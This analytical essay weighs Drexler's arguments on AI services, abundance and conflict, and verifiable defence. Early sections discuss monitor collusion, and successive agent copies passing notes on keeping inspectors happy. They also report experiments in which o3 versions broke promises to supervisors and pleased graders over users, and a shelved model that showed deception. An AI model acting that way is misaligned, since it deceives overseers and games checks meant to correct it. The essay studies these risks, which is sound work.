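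Drexler expects different training, opposing roles and limited communication to keep AI systems from colluding. He is probably right that collusion is harder to sustain among many systems that differ from one another. But systems with a shared blind spot can miss the same problem without colluding. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and they train them on much of the same material, so a ministry that used models from three companies as critics might get less variety than it expected.

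### Why people might build agents anyway

An agent that needs no supervision may be more useful, and then companies that use such agents will beat those that don't. Drexler replied in 2019 that speed matters mainly in what he called tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, where he expected people to hand control to AI. Strategic decisions allow more time. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can choose one quickly. He also expected senior people to keep their authority because they would not want to lose it.

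This is convincing for a minister choosing between three plans, but less so for the thousands of medium-sized decisions below that level. Suppose the vaccine plant involves 4,000 decisions that each deserve half an hour of a person's attention. Ten reviewers working 40 hours a week would need five weeks. If AI could finish the design in one week, a company that skipped the reviews would have it five weeks sooner. Drug regulators would probably forbid skipping them for a vaccine plant, but nobody would forbid it for an advertising campaign or a computer game. People could review only the most important decisions, with AI helping to pick them out, but the systems would then work for longer on their own.

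Drexler never assumed that such incentives would disappear. He wrote in the 2019 report that people would probably build general agents "unless actively prevented", because so many of them want to, and that the AI services he described would make this easier. He also saw no sharp line between a safe service and a dangerous agent. One of his examples is a system with internet access whose objective is to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid.

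Drexler's 2019 report came out just before the industry took a different course from the one he described. Instead of building many narrow models, developers turned to training a few very general ones and adapting them. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that the services model needed an update for this reason. Drexler answers this well in *The Open Agency Model*, where he explains that the structure describes roles and that one large model could fill any or all of them, so the structure still applies when developers rely on a few general models.

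But the structure loses a safeguard. A narrow system that orders tanks would lack the ability to break into the supplier's computers. A general model in the same job may have that ability, so the ministry has to rely on limiting what the model is allowed to do. Drexler's *The Resource Frame* likewise describes tasks as bounded in "authority and resources, not capability". The vaccine plant would therefore depend on passwords, spending limits and inspections, while the 2019 design could also have relied on the limited abilities of each system.

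Long tasks raise a further difficulty. Suppose the ministry asks an AI system to keep the finished plant running for ten years. A system that stopped at the first obstacle would be useless, so it has to keep pursuing that task through breakdowns, strikes and changes of supplier. This persistence looks a lot like having a lasting goal.

Drexler answers that a long task needs knowledge to carry over from one stage to the next, but doesn't need a single AI that persists throughout. The ministry could start a fresh copy of the model every month, give it the plant's records and tell it what to do until the next one takes over. This would help, because the ministry could change the instructions each month and no copy would have a long-term plan to defend. But a purpose could still pass from copy to copy through the records. If each copy leaves its successor notes on how to keep output high, and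 some of the notes explain how to keep inspectors happy, the plant as a whole may pursue an aim that nobody set. Drexler acknowledged in 2019 that whole systems can drift towards gaining resources and preserving themselves, as economies do, and he called for more study of how combinations of services might start to behave like agents.

### What training has taught recent models

Some experimental evidence now challenges Drexler's argument about selection. The evidence concerns reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. In 2019 Drexler wrote that these rewards guide training but are "not sources of value for agents". Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models nevertheless learn to aim for a high score from the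 grader.

This is hard to test because a model that serves its developer and a model that serves the grader behave identically when the developer and the grader favor the same behavior. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, therefore trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. A second copy learned the opposite. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

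The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3. An early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version often made the choice explicit in its written reasoning. In a separate example, which the researchers picked for its clarity, a user asked for an odd number and the model gave an even one because it had seen that the grader rewarded even numbers.

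The run was meant to build capabilities and included no safety training, so these were not the models that OpenAI's customers used. Nearly all the tests involved coding. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. This was a training-course project that tested only one model, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make a model work for its grader.

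Part of this evidence fits Drexler's view. The experiment did not reveal a drive to survive, and a model that does whatever its grader likes resembles the systems selected to please that he worries about. But the evidence weakens his inference that systems selected for good performance will do the job as intended, because training can only select for performance that the grader scores well. If the system designing the plant's ventilation had learned to satisfy the inspector, it would do excellent work wherever the inspector measured the right things, but might do anything elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues add that such a model may also score well on tests of its alignment, meaning how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend. The critics and monitors in an open agency would probably come from the same kind of training, so they could all share this fault.

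Researchers have begun to work out why the habit spreads. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training is one such pressure and makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its deliberately simple model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, as long as the training is varied enough.

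A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training consists of 1,000 rounds spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, and the odds of a habit rise by 1 per cent in each round where it helps. A habit that helps with only one kind of task gets ten such rounds, so its odds rise by about 10 per cent. The habit of working out what the grader wants helps in all 1,000 rounds, so its odds rise by a factor of about 21,000. Even if they started at 1 to 10,000, they would end at about 2 to 1. Real training is much messier, and safety training may lower these odds.

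If the hypothesis is right, the industry's move from narrow systems to general ones weakens Drexler's argument more than it first appeared to. A general theory of graders would have been of little use to a service trained only on translation, but it is much more useful to a model trained on thousands of kinds of task, whatever role that model later fills.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This is reassuring about the models of 2026, but it offers almost no support for the view that people could steer AI in a hypercapable world, where its capabilities would no longer be so limited.

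Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a new model after it fell short in alignment tests. This supports Drexler's view that people can still choose among systems, since the company held the model back despite strong commercial reasons to release it. But the reported problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, which an open agency relies on its systems to do. Capable models are evidently not automatically steerable, even when the developer is trying to make them so.

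### One safe design and many developers

Drexler argues that the burden of proof falls mostly on his opponents, because they have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he only has to show that some designs do not. This is a correct reply to people who think that capability itself creates the danger. Planners need a stricter standard, because they have to know that the AI people actually build will stay under control. Suppose 20 developers can build extremely capable AI, and each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it steerable. If those chances are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is only 36 per cent.

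Drexler does not think every AI system has to stay under human direction. In his 2019 report he argued that people who already had superintelligent services could use them to contain a dangerous agent, because the defenders could have far more computing power, intelligence and equipment than the agent. If such defences stopped nine out of ten failures before they did serious damage, the chance of avoiding a disaster would rise from 36 to about 90 per cent. Drexler says in *The Open Agency Model* that containment would not require a world-dominating AI, though it "may require a degree of human coordination that is difficult to achieve".

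## Would far greater resources weaken the motives for conflict?

Human coordination is difficult partly because states compete for land, energy and wealth. Drexler argues that the prospect of a huge expansion in resources would remove much of this reason for conflict, if leaders understand it in time. He made this case in a 2018 talk and a 2024 article, both called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Each describes two parties, A and B, who divide a stock of resources.

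Suppose A and B start with 50 units of resources each. If the total cannot grow, B loses whatever A gains. If it grows to 150, both can gain, but a party that takes 90 per cent leaves the other with 15, much less than it had before. If it grows to 100,000, a party left with 10 per cent has 10,000, or 200 times what it started with. Drexler concluded in the talk that both sides should then settle for a reasonable division, because a larger share adds little and "greed brings risk".

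Both sides can gain from a very unequal split long before the total has grown a thousandfold. At five times today's total, a 10 per cent share equals the 50 units that each party started with, so any further growth would leave both sides better off. This strengthens Drexler's argument, because a tenfold or twentyfold expansion is much easier to fit on Earth than a thousandfold one.

He also expects fewer quarrels about fairness. Suppose A wants equal shares, while B has four times as many people and wants to divide everything by population. Today, A would get 50 units under its own rule and 20 under B's. After a thousandfold expansion, it would get 50,000 or 20,000, so it might accept either rule to avoid a long dispute that would delay both outcomes.

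### When does a grab pay?

People usually value extra resources less when they already have plenty. Drexler represents this with logarithmic utility, in which holding Q units is worth ln Q, so each doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility. He argues with diagrams and does not calculate how likely a grab must be to succeed to be worth attempting. The calculations here use his assumptions but are not his. A and B start with half the resources each, and one of them considers trying to take 90 per cent.

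If the total grows by a factor of G and the parties split it evenly, each gains ln G. Taking 90 per cent instead of 50 adds

ln(0.9 / 0.5) = ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59

whatever the total is. When the total grows by half, an even split brings a gain of only 0.41, so the larger share adds another 145 per cent. When the total grows a thousandfold, an even split brings a gain of 6.9, and the larger share adds just 8.5 per cent.

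Taking a larger share gains a party little compared with growth, but a party that could do so safely would want to just as much in a rich world, because the larger share is worth 0.59 in both cases. The size of the expansion affects the decision only if trying to take a larger share could put the expansion at risk.

Suppose that a failed grab forfeits the expansion and leaves both parties where they began. The grab is then worth trying only if its chance of success is above

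ln G / (ln G + 0.59)

which is 41 per cent when the total would have grown by half and 92 per cent when it would have grown a thousandfold. But suppose instead that the expansion goes ahead whoever wins, and the loser gets 10 per cent of the enlarged total. Compared with an even split, losing costs ln 5, or 1.61, and winning adds 0.59. The chance of success must then be above 1.61 / (1.61 + 0.59), or 73 per cent, and G no longer appears in the formula.

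| Growth of the total | What the larger share adds to the gain from an even split | Chance of success needed if failure forfeits the expansion | Chance needed if the loser gets 10% of the enlarged total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 145% | 41% | 73% |
| 15 times | 22% | 82% | 73% |
| 1,000 times | 8.5% | 92% | 73% |

The argument therefore depends on conflict destroying the gains from abundance. Forfeiting those gains means losing a third of the possible total if resources would have grown by half, but 99.9 per cent if they would have grown a thousandfold. Drexler mentions global destruction as a possible result of conflict, which is a reasonable fear if the conflict is between nuclear powers, but less reasonable if it is a coup, a sabotage campaign or the quick seizure of a disputed island.

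Fast growth would also make some damage easier to repair. An economy that doubles every year could lose 90 per cent of its factories and rebuild them in a little over three years, though the deaths would be permanent. Even without such growth, West Germany and Japan, both ruined by the Second World War, were richer by the end of the 1950s than they had been before it. *War! What is it Good For?*, which compares countries' incomes between 1960 and 2000, concludes that fighting does not benefit economic growth. But a war can harm growth without destroying anything close to 99.9 per cent of a country's future.

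Drexler acknowledges in a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that logarithmic utility has limits. Someone who receives $100,000 a year would be much keener to double it than to turn a windfall of $100 million a year into $200 million, although the logarithm treats the two steps as equal. He infers that the value of an outcome depends on what people already have when they choose. This helps his case, because if each doubling were worth half as much as the one before, for example, a party that would get 10 per cent after losing would need a 90 per cent chance of success instead of 73.

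The same footnote adds the harder condition that leaders must face "in effect a single-step decision" about the whole expansion, because a series of small decisions would not have the same effect. Governments usually look a year or an election ahead. If the economy doubled every year and a failed grab meant losing only that year's growth, a government that looked one year ahead would need a 54 per cent chance of success to justify the attempt. It could face that choice ten times during a thousandfold expansion without ever facing the single decision that Drexler describes.

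### Rank, land and power

Some things do not become more plentiful when production grows. Economists call a good positional if its value depends on having more of it than other people. Drexler said in the talk, in all seriousness, that billionaires would stay on top and build starships, while the poor would "only have orbital spacecraft". This would suit the people already on top, but it offers nothing to a state that wants to overtake its rival, because only one can be the leading power.

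Suppose the model is changed so that a state cares equally about its own wealth and the ratio of its wealth to its rival's, both measured logarithmically. Growth that both sides share does not change the ratio, but moving from equal shares to 90 and 10 per cent multiplies it by nine. If failure would forfeit a thousandfold expansion, the chance of success the state needs to justify trying for the larger share falls from 92 per cent in the original model to 71 per cent. It falls to 25 per cent if the ratio makes up nine-tenths of what the state cares about.

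Drexler accepts that concern for status can limit his argument, and hopes that high living standards for everyone will soften that concern. He is less hopeful about political power, which two governments cannot both hold over the same province, however rich they are. He writes that "the value placed on power over others remains problematic".

Far greater resources would weaken some motives for fighting over land but not others. A state that wants an oilfield for its energy would lose interest if solar power became much cheaper, and Drexler predicted that policies of fighting over resources in the South China Sea would come to "look absurd". That is plausible for the gas under the seabed, but the islands and reefs there also serve as military bases and symbols of sovereignty, which cheap energy cannot replace. Expanding production could even make ordinary land more valuable, because governments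 that needed room for solar panels might start to want deserts that have little value today.

Rich states could try to buy what they want. The political scientist James Fearon points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that France sold Louisiana and Russia sold Alaska to the United States, and that President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. Fearon thinks nationalism has made such deals harder for leaders to defend at home. Abundance gives the buyer more to offer, but a seller who has become equally rich will want a correspondingly higher price.

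### People who always want more

The logarithm may also be the wrong description of what rich people want. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers people who have some desires they can satisfy and others they never can. In its main example, a person who spends x dollars on basic comforts and y dollars on personal projects gets a value of

√x + 0.025y

Suppose people can spend money on their own comfort or on projects, such as simulations of themselves or new communities that live according to their own culture. The first few dollars spent on comfort are worth far more to them than the same dollars spent on projects. Each further dollar of comfort is worth less, and once they have spent $400 on it, an extra dollar is worth the same either way. A person with $10,000 therefore spends $9,600 on projects. If that person became a thousand times richer, they would still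 spend only $400 on comfort and would spend the other $9,999,600 on projects. The richer such people become, the more they behave as if every dollar were worth the same.

A party of that kind has a much weaker incentive to behave well. An example would be a government that wanted to fill as much of space as possible with its own religion or way of life. If failure would forfeit a thousandfold expansion, such a party would need only a 56 per cent chance of success to try for 90 per cent of the enlarged total, while the logarithmic party would need a 92 per cent chance. If the loser would still get a tenth of the total, it would need only an even chance.

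Forethought adds that people with unlimited wants may come to control most resources, because they accept risks that easily satisfied people would refuse. It expects this to happen partly through trade, which suggests a peaceful bargain in which a state that mainly wanted comfort and safety at home could get both by giving up its claim to distant resources. Forethought is very unsure what people will want once resources are far greater, but even a few powerful actors with unlimited wants could be enough to start a conflict.

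Shared ideals offer another way to avoid conflict. Forethought uses the term "moral public goods" for things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Suppose a million people each value spending on their own projects a thousand times as much as the same spending on a shared ideal. Acting alone, each would spend everything on personal projects. If they all agreed to fund the ideal instead, each would see a million times as much spent on something they value a thousandth as much, and so be a thousand times better off.

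Two rival governments would gain far less from such an agreement. Pooling their resources only doubles what each could spend alone, so the deal is worthwhile only if each values the common project at least half as highly as its own. Shared ideals can also strengthen the two camps. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist who values the nation's benefit a hundred times as much as a universal good gains more by cooperating with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide.

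Even people who agree on an ideal would each prefer that others paid for it. Forethought looked for voluntary contracts to solve this problem and found none it trusted. A contract that requires everyone to sign fails if one person refuses, and one that requires only 90 per cent tempts people to hold out and hope that others will sign. Forethought's preferred solution is a government that can tax, but rival states have no government above them.

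### Why states fight when both could gain

In his main argument, Fearon asks why war happens at all, since it costs both sides something and they should be able to find a peaceful settlement that both prefer. In his example, two parties can divide $100, or they can each pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them at least $31. He shows that such settlements exist under very broad conditions.

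Fearon's account is a problem for Drexler, whose case emphasises that abundance would create outcomes both sides prefer to conflict. Fearon argues that such outcomes already exist, and that states sometimes fight anyway. Abundance could still help by making more settlements acceptable. Fearon weighs the losses from war against what the parties hope to win, so if they no longer care much about a larger share, even slight losses will seem large by comparison.

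But abundance could also have the opposite effect. Suppose the prize grew to $100,000 while fighting still cost each party $20. If they valued every dollar equally, each would refuse any offer below $49,980, and the range of acceptable settlements would shrink from 40 per cent of the prize to 0.04 per cent. *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict* (Gartzke, 2023) quotes the economist Thomas Malthus, who made a similar point about cattle. He wrote that the Tartars were richer in cattle than the Arabs and so had more to gain from plundering one another.

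Fearon thinks that rational states fail to reach settlements mainly because they have private information or cannot trust each other's promises. In his example, two parties dispute $100, and fighting would cost each of them $20. If both are certain of winning, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of the $100 can give both that much. They would still be unable to agree if the prize and the costs were a thousand times larger. But if each expected fighting to cost more than half the prize, they would settle even though both were sure they would win.

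States often cannot correct such mistakes by talking. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side even odds if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had told them about the improvement, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it. Advanced AI could create more secrets of this kind. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post that applies Fearon's theory, notes that satellites can help analysts estimate the capacity of a rival's data centres but cannot show which algorithms run in them.

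Even when neither side has secrets, a state that is about to become much stronger cannot easily and convincingly promise not to use its strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still can. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie all the problems of this type that Fearon describes. A hypercapable world could produce such shifts, since a short lead in time becomes a large lead in capacity when capacity doubles quickly.

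Suppose A and B are equally strong and face Fearon's choice over $100. Next year the total will be $100,000, but A will be too strong for B to resist. B can fight now, which is worth $30 to it, or wait and accept whatever A leaves it. If war would prevent the expansion, B should wait as long as it expects more than $30, or 0.03 per cent of next year's total. Drexler's argument works very well in this case, because B needs to trust A only a little. But if the expansion would happen even after a war, fighting now gives B an even chance at the whole $100,000, so B should wait only if it trusts A to leave it nearly half.

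B might also care more about its independence than about money. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that other countries would much prefer a share of AI's abundance to a nuclear war if they could rely on getting it. But the post also estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that a country that developed superintelligence alone would become too powerful for anyone to hold to its promises. Drexler would address this by making states secure whatever their rivals intend, which requires defences as well as wealth.

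### What the history of rich countries suggests

Many countries are far richer than they were two centuries ago, so there is some evidence about how wealth affects war. In *To conquer or compel*, Gartzke and Rohner (2010) conclude that high-income states fight less often to seize territory and other tangible assets, but more often to impose policies they prefer. Their explanation is that development makes states less willing to fight over some issues but better able to send forces abroad. These opposing effects may explain why researchers long failed to find a clear relationship between a country's income and how often it fights other states.

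Gartzke's later paper analyzes three datasets on conflicts between states. He finds that battle deaths fall as countries develop, both for the developed country and for its opponent. He argues that this is because land and minerals matter less to a modern economy, while high wages make occupying another country expensive. The 1991 Gulf War illustrates the difference in motives. Iraq had seized Kuwait for its oil and cash, and any allies would have wanted a share. The United States could lead a coalition of more than 30 countries because restoring Kuwait's borders was a goal they could all achieve together.

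This supports Drexler's claim that wealth weakens the motive for plunder. But Gartzke warns that when rich countries do fight over a policy or form of government that both consider fundamental, the war is likely to be especially bloody. He gives the two world wars as examples.

Countries may be more likely to fight while they are becoming rich than once they are rich. Boehmer and Sobek (2005), in *Violent Adolescence*, found that countries at a middle level of development were the most likely to enter military conflicts with other states. Very poor countries lack the means to pursue territorial claims, and rich ones no longer want to. If AI made poor countries richer quickly, some of them might therefore become able to fight over territory before they lost interest in it.

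Some of the benefits of growing richer may also no longer be available to the most powerful rivals. *How the Wealth of Nations Conditions the Liberal Peace* examines disputes from 1885 to 1992 and finds that being democracies does little to keep two countries out of deadly disputes if the poorer one's income is below $1,400 per person. The United States and China are both already far above that threshold, so more wealth would not take them across it.

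Wealth is much more clearly associated with peace within countries than between them. Gartzke notes that studies have repeatedly found civil war to be more common in poor countries, although this is partly because war makes countries poor. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, only eight of which were between states. Relieving poverty might therefore prevent much violence even if it did nothing to reconcile the great powers.

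Rivalry over resources may explain only a small share of wars between states. Lebow (2013), in *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security or material interests*, classified the motives of the states that started 94 wars involving great or rising powers since 1648. Standing, meaning rank and honour, was a primary or secondary motive in 62. Security accounted for 19, revenge for 11 and material interests for eight. These classifications require judgement, since leaders who fight for prestige often claim to be defending themselves, but a few doubtful cases could not explain the gap between 62 and eight.

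Most of the eight wars over material interests took place in the eighteenth century. Lebow thinks they became rare because leaders learned from Adam Smith and later economists that the world's wealth could grow, so one country's gain need not be another's loss. This is an earlier form of Drexler's argument, and growth of a few per cent a year was apparently enough to make it persuasive. If Lebow is right, a thousandfold expansion would have few wars over material interests left to prevent, and growth cannot satisfy the desire for standing, which he found to be a more common motive.

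Drexler writes that competition for resources is only one cause of conflict, but is the original source of others, including religion, ethnicity and grievance, going back to tribes that fought for land. He adds that the effects of this competition would persist indefinitely even if it disappeared. If so, abundance might do little to reduce the hatreds that scarcity has already created.

Leaders may not weigh the odds carefully. In *Why Nations Still Fight*, Lebow (2025) studied every significant use of force between states since 1945 and found serious miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them. In his earlier data, states that started wars since 1648 won about half of them militarily and achieved their political goals in about a quarter. A party that values resources logarithmically, and would get a tenth of the total after losing, should not start a war at these odds. Leaders who overlooked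 such poor odds might also overlook the much larger losses that Drexler wants them to consider.

Lebow expected in 2013 that wars involving great or rising powers would become much rarer. But Uppsala University counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records began in 1946. Two years are too few to establish a trend, and there are more states now than in 1946. Still, the world as a whole was richer than ever, and that did not prevent Russia's war in Ukraine, which killed at least 94,700 people in 2025.

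AI might also undo the reasons that Gartzke gives for peace among rich countries. If conquest stopped being profitable because soldiers were expensive and land added little to a modern economy, it would become profitable again once robots could hold territory cheaply and industry ran on vast solar fields. The conquered people would also matter less to the conqueror, who would no longer need their labor.

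## Could defence become strong enough to end the security dilemma?

If robots made conquest profitable again, no state could assume its neighbours had no interest in invading. Each would want defences that would work whatever its neighbours intended. Drexler thinks AI-driven production could supply such defences. He starts from *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis.

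### Jervis's four cases

Jervis asked when a state can make itself safer without making others less safe. Part of his answer depends on how much the state must spend to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. If that amount is 50 cents, two nervous states can both end up safe, because each responds to the other's build-up with a smaller one and the arms race slows down. If it is two dollars, defence is so expensive that both are tempted to build forces for attack instead, and perhaps to attack first.

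His answer also depends on whether neighbours can tell that a state is arming only for defence. A state that builds little besides forts does not look like an invader, because forts cannot cross a border. If it builds tanks, which can either defend a border or cross it, its neighbours have to guess its intentions.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States cannot tell defensive forces from offensive ones | The most dangerous case. Peaceful states have to arm like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close | The dilemma exists but is milder, and states of similar strength can both be fairly safe. Most of history |
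| States can tell them apart | Peaceful states can choose defensive forces and get warning when others do not, but aggression may still pay | The safest case. Europe before 1914, if its leaders had understood their weapons |

Before 1914, Europe's leaders believed that attack had the advantage, although machine guns and barbed wire had given it to defence. They armed and mobilised according to that belief. Good defences will reassure governments only if those governments believe they work.

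In a footnote to *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler writes that AI could move the world from Jervis's most dangerous case towards the safest. Inspection would make it possible to tell defensive forces from offensive ones, and AI would design defences that threaten nobody. He had already made an argument that assumes less and holds even if attack keeps its advantage.

### Outnumbering the attack

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler calls the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that states deploy offensive and defensive systems on roughly the same scale. He argues that mass production combined with verification would let them deploy far more defensive systems than offensive ones. He gives no figures, so any figures in this section are not his.

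Suppose two states can each build forces worth 100 a year, and stopping an attack costs five times as much as launching it. If one state spends everything on attack, the other needs 500 to be safe but has only 100. Now suppose both agree to spend no more than 5 on attack and put the other 95 into defence. Defence still costs five times as much as attack, but each state can now stop an attack worth 19, nearly four times what its rival has, so neither can win by attacking.

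In general, the defender is safe if

attack spending ≤ defence spending / k

where k is the cost of stopping one unit of attack, here 5. The limit has to apply to the amount each state spends and not to its share of the budget. A state with a budget of 300 could overwhelm the smaller one by spending just 7 per cent of it on attack, since the smaller state could stop an attack worth 20 at most. The stronger power would therefore have to give up more, which may be the hardest part of such an agreement to sell.

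This is the case in Jervis's table where attack has the advantage but states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Jervis thought such states could be fairly safe if the advantage was small. Drexler's argument implies that a verified limit could make them safe even if the advantage was large.

The arrangement depends on verifying the limit, and a low limit is much easier to police. With a limit of 5, a state would have to hide forces worth another 14 before it could break through. With a limit of 15, each state would have 85 left for defence and could stop an attack worth 17, so a cheat would need to hide only a little over 2.

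A state could also abandon the agreement openly and switch all its factories to weapons for attack. After one year of building under the limit of 5, it could add 8.3 a month, while its rival's factories, also at full capacity, added enough defence to stop another 1.7 a month. The rival's defences would fail in about two months. A larger stock of defences would last longer. Rapid growth would let a state build enormous defences, but it would also shorten the warning they provide, because if output doubles every year, everything a state has ever built amounts to less than a year and a half of current production.

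### How an inspection can keep secrets

States have often refused inspections because an inspector who can confirm that a missile is legal can also learn how to defeat it. Structured transparency is meant to separate these two kinds of knowledge. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term, which Drexler suggested, for systems that enforce agreed rules about who learns what, when, and what they can do with it. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can show a guard that a bag is safe without revealing what is inside.

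Trask and colleagues describe three obstacles. Anyone who receives information can copy it and use it for something else. Information also comes in bundles, so a customer who shows a bar their ID to prove their age also reveals their name and address. A trusted third party can avoid both problems, but then somebody has to watch that party.

Suppose an inspection has to check a Red factory that makes short-range interceptor drones. Red's treaty with Blue forbids it to make long-range attack drones there, but Red does not want Blue to learn how the interceptors find their targets.

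1. Red and Blue agree on a single question: has any aircraft with a range of more than 50 kilometres left the factory? The system will answer a different question only if both governments enter their digital keys. Trask and colleagues call this flow governance.
2. Scanners at every exit record the shape, weight and battery size of whatever passes, and attach a digital signature to each reading so that Red cannot alter it later. This is input verification.
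3. A sealed computer at the factory compares the readings with the limit. Blue never sees the readings, which gives Red input privacy.
4. Once a month the computer reports yes or no. It does not report how many interceptors left or when, because Blue could use those details to work out Red's plans. This is output privacy.
5. The computer also produces a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed program on all the signed readings. This is output verification.

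If the answer is yes, Blue's inspectors are allowed to open the suspect crate. *Security without Dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) proposes rules of this kind, including a fixed number of questions, delays before sensitive data become available, and permissions that widen as evidence of a violation builds up.

Red might learn to fool the scanners, so Blue would also want to open some crates at random. If Red hid 50 attack drones among 5,000 crates, opening 100 crates would give Blue a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one drone, and opening 300 would give it about a 95 per cent chance. Blue doesn't need to open every crate, as long as Red cannot predict which ones it will choose.

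Physicists have found a way to do something similar with nuclear warheads. Trask and colleagues cite a 2014 method in which an inspector fires neutrons through a warhead and counts how many reach each detector. The counts would normally reveal the design, so the owner loads each detector beforehand with the number that will bring a genuine warhead's total to an agreed figure. If 300 neutrons should reach a detector and the agreed total is 1,000, the owner loads 700. A genuine warhead gives 1,000 everywhere, so the inspector learns nothing about its design, while a fake gives a different pattern. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors to use on which warhead, so if the owner prepares false numbers for a fake, they will probably be used on the wrong warhead.

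Rivals have accepted less elaborate inspections before. Drexler mentions that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect missile sites and factories, and exposed their silos to satellites. He also mentions surveillance flights over each other's bases, although the treaty that allowed those flights dates from 1992, just after the Soviet Union dissolved. These arrangements let each side check particular facts while the other kept most of its secrets.

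But the Cold War inspectors were looking for large missiles, which needed large factories. A robot workshop that builds attack drones might fit in an ordinary warehouse, and if Red hadn't declared it, Blue would learn nothing about it by inspecting the factory Red had declared. To find it, Blue would have to track motors, batteries and electricity throughout Red's economy. Cyberweapons would be harder still to find, because building them doesn't require even a warehouse. Structured transparency can limit what inspectors learn from each place they monitor, but hypercapability would give them many more places to monitor.

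### Software that both sides can check

Blue also has to trust the program in the sealed computer, which Red's AI may have written. In *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* (2024), Drexler proposes formal verification, with AI writing both the program and its proof. A separate proof checker then tests every step of the proof. The checker is small and simple, so Blue could write its own. Neither government would have to trust the AI, because the checker would reject a proof that contained a mistake or a trick.

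The same feature makes proof-writing a good task for AI to practise. The checker clearly accepts or rejects each proof, a mistake wastes only computing time, and every accepted proof is a reliable example for training the next model.

People have already verified some important software by hand. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, lists the core of an operating system, a compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols, and expects AI to make verification mainstream. The operating system core, seL4, lets each program reach only the data and devices it has explicit permission to use. An unverified AI system could therefore study all of Red's scans while verified software stopped it from sending out anything but the monthly yes or no. Even if the AI were working for Blue, 12 such answers a year could not convey the design of an interceptor.

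A proof about a program assumes that the computer follows the program's instructions correctly. Drexler points out that attackers can corrupt some memory chips by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells, and that a manufacturer could tamper with a chip before anyone installs it. He thinks confidence can build up from an imperfect start. For example, Red could supply 20 identical computers, and Blue could choose one to install and take the other 19 apart. Red would take a great risk if it tampered with many of them, and if it tampered with only one, Blue would probably not install that one.

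Verified software would also defend a country directly, but *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, by Galois, a company in the field, describes verified systems as still rare, expensive and mostly isolated from one another. Cheaper proofs would help with the cost, but hospitals and power companies would still have to replace their existing software.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

There is no single offence-defence balance, because the cost of stopping an invasion depends on geography. *You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance* illustrates this with three imaginary countries, one flat, one mountainous and one with long coasts. The balance also depends on how much both sides spend, which matters a great deal in a world where everyone can build far more.

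*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models an invasion across a border with several possible crossings. Suppose there are ten crossings, each with room for 100 attackers, and each defender at a crossing stops two attackers. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has 200 troops, the defender has 20 at each crossing. The attacker sends 100 to each of two crossings, loses 40 at each, and gets 120 through. If each side has 500, the defender has 50 at each crossing, and no attackers get through. Building up both armies therefore helps the attacker at first, but helps the defender once it has enough troops to stop an attack at every crossing.

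Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern with software flaws. If a program has N flaws and each side finds some of them at random, the number that only the attacker knows about is, on average,

A × (1 − D / N)

where A and D are the numbers that the attacker and the defender find. Out of 1,000 flaws, the attacker has 90 to itself if each side finds 100, and 250 if each finds 500. If each finds 900, the number is back down to 90, and if both find everything it is zero.

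This supports Drexler, since AI could let defenders find nearly every flaw. But in the model, a flaw becomes harmless once the defender finds it, whereas in practice somebody still has to write a repair and every user has to install it. If defenders found all 1,000 flaws in the example but had repaired only 300 by the time an attacker also found them all, the attacker could use the other 700.

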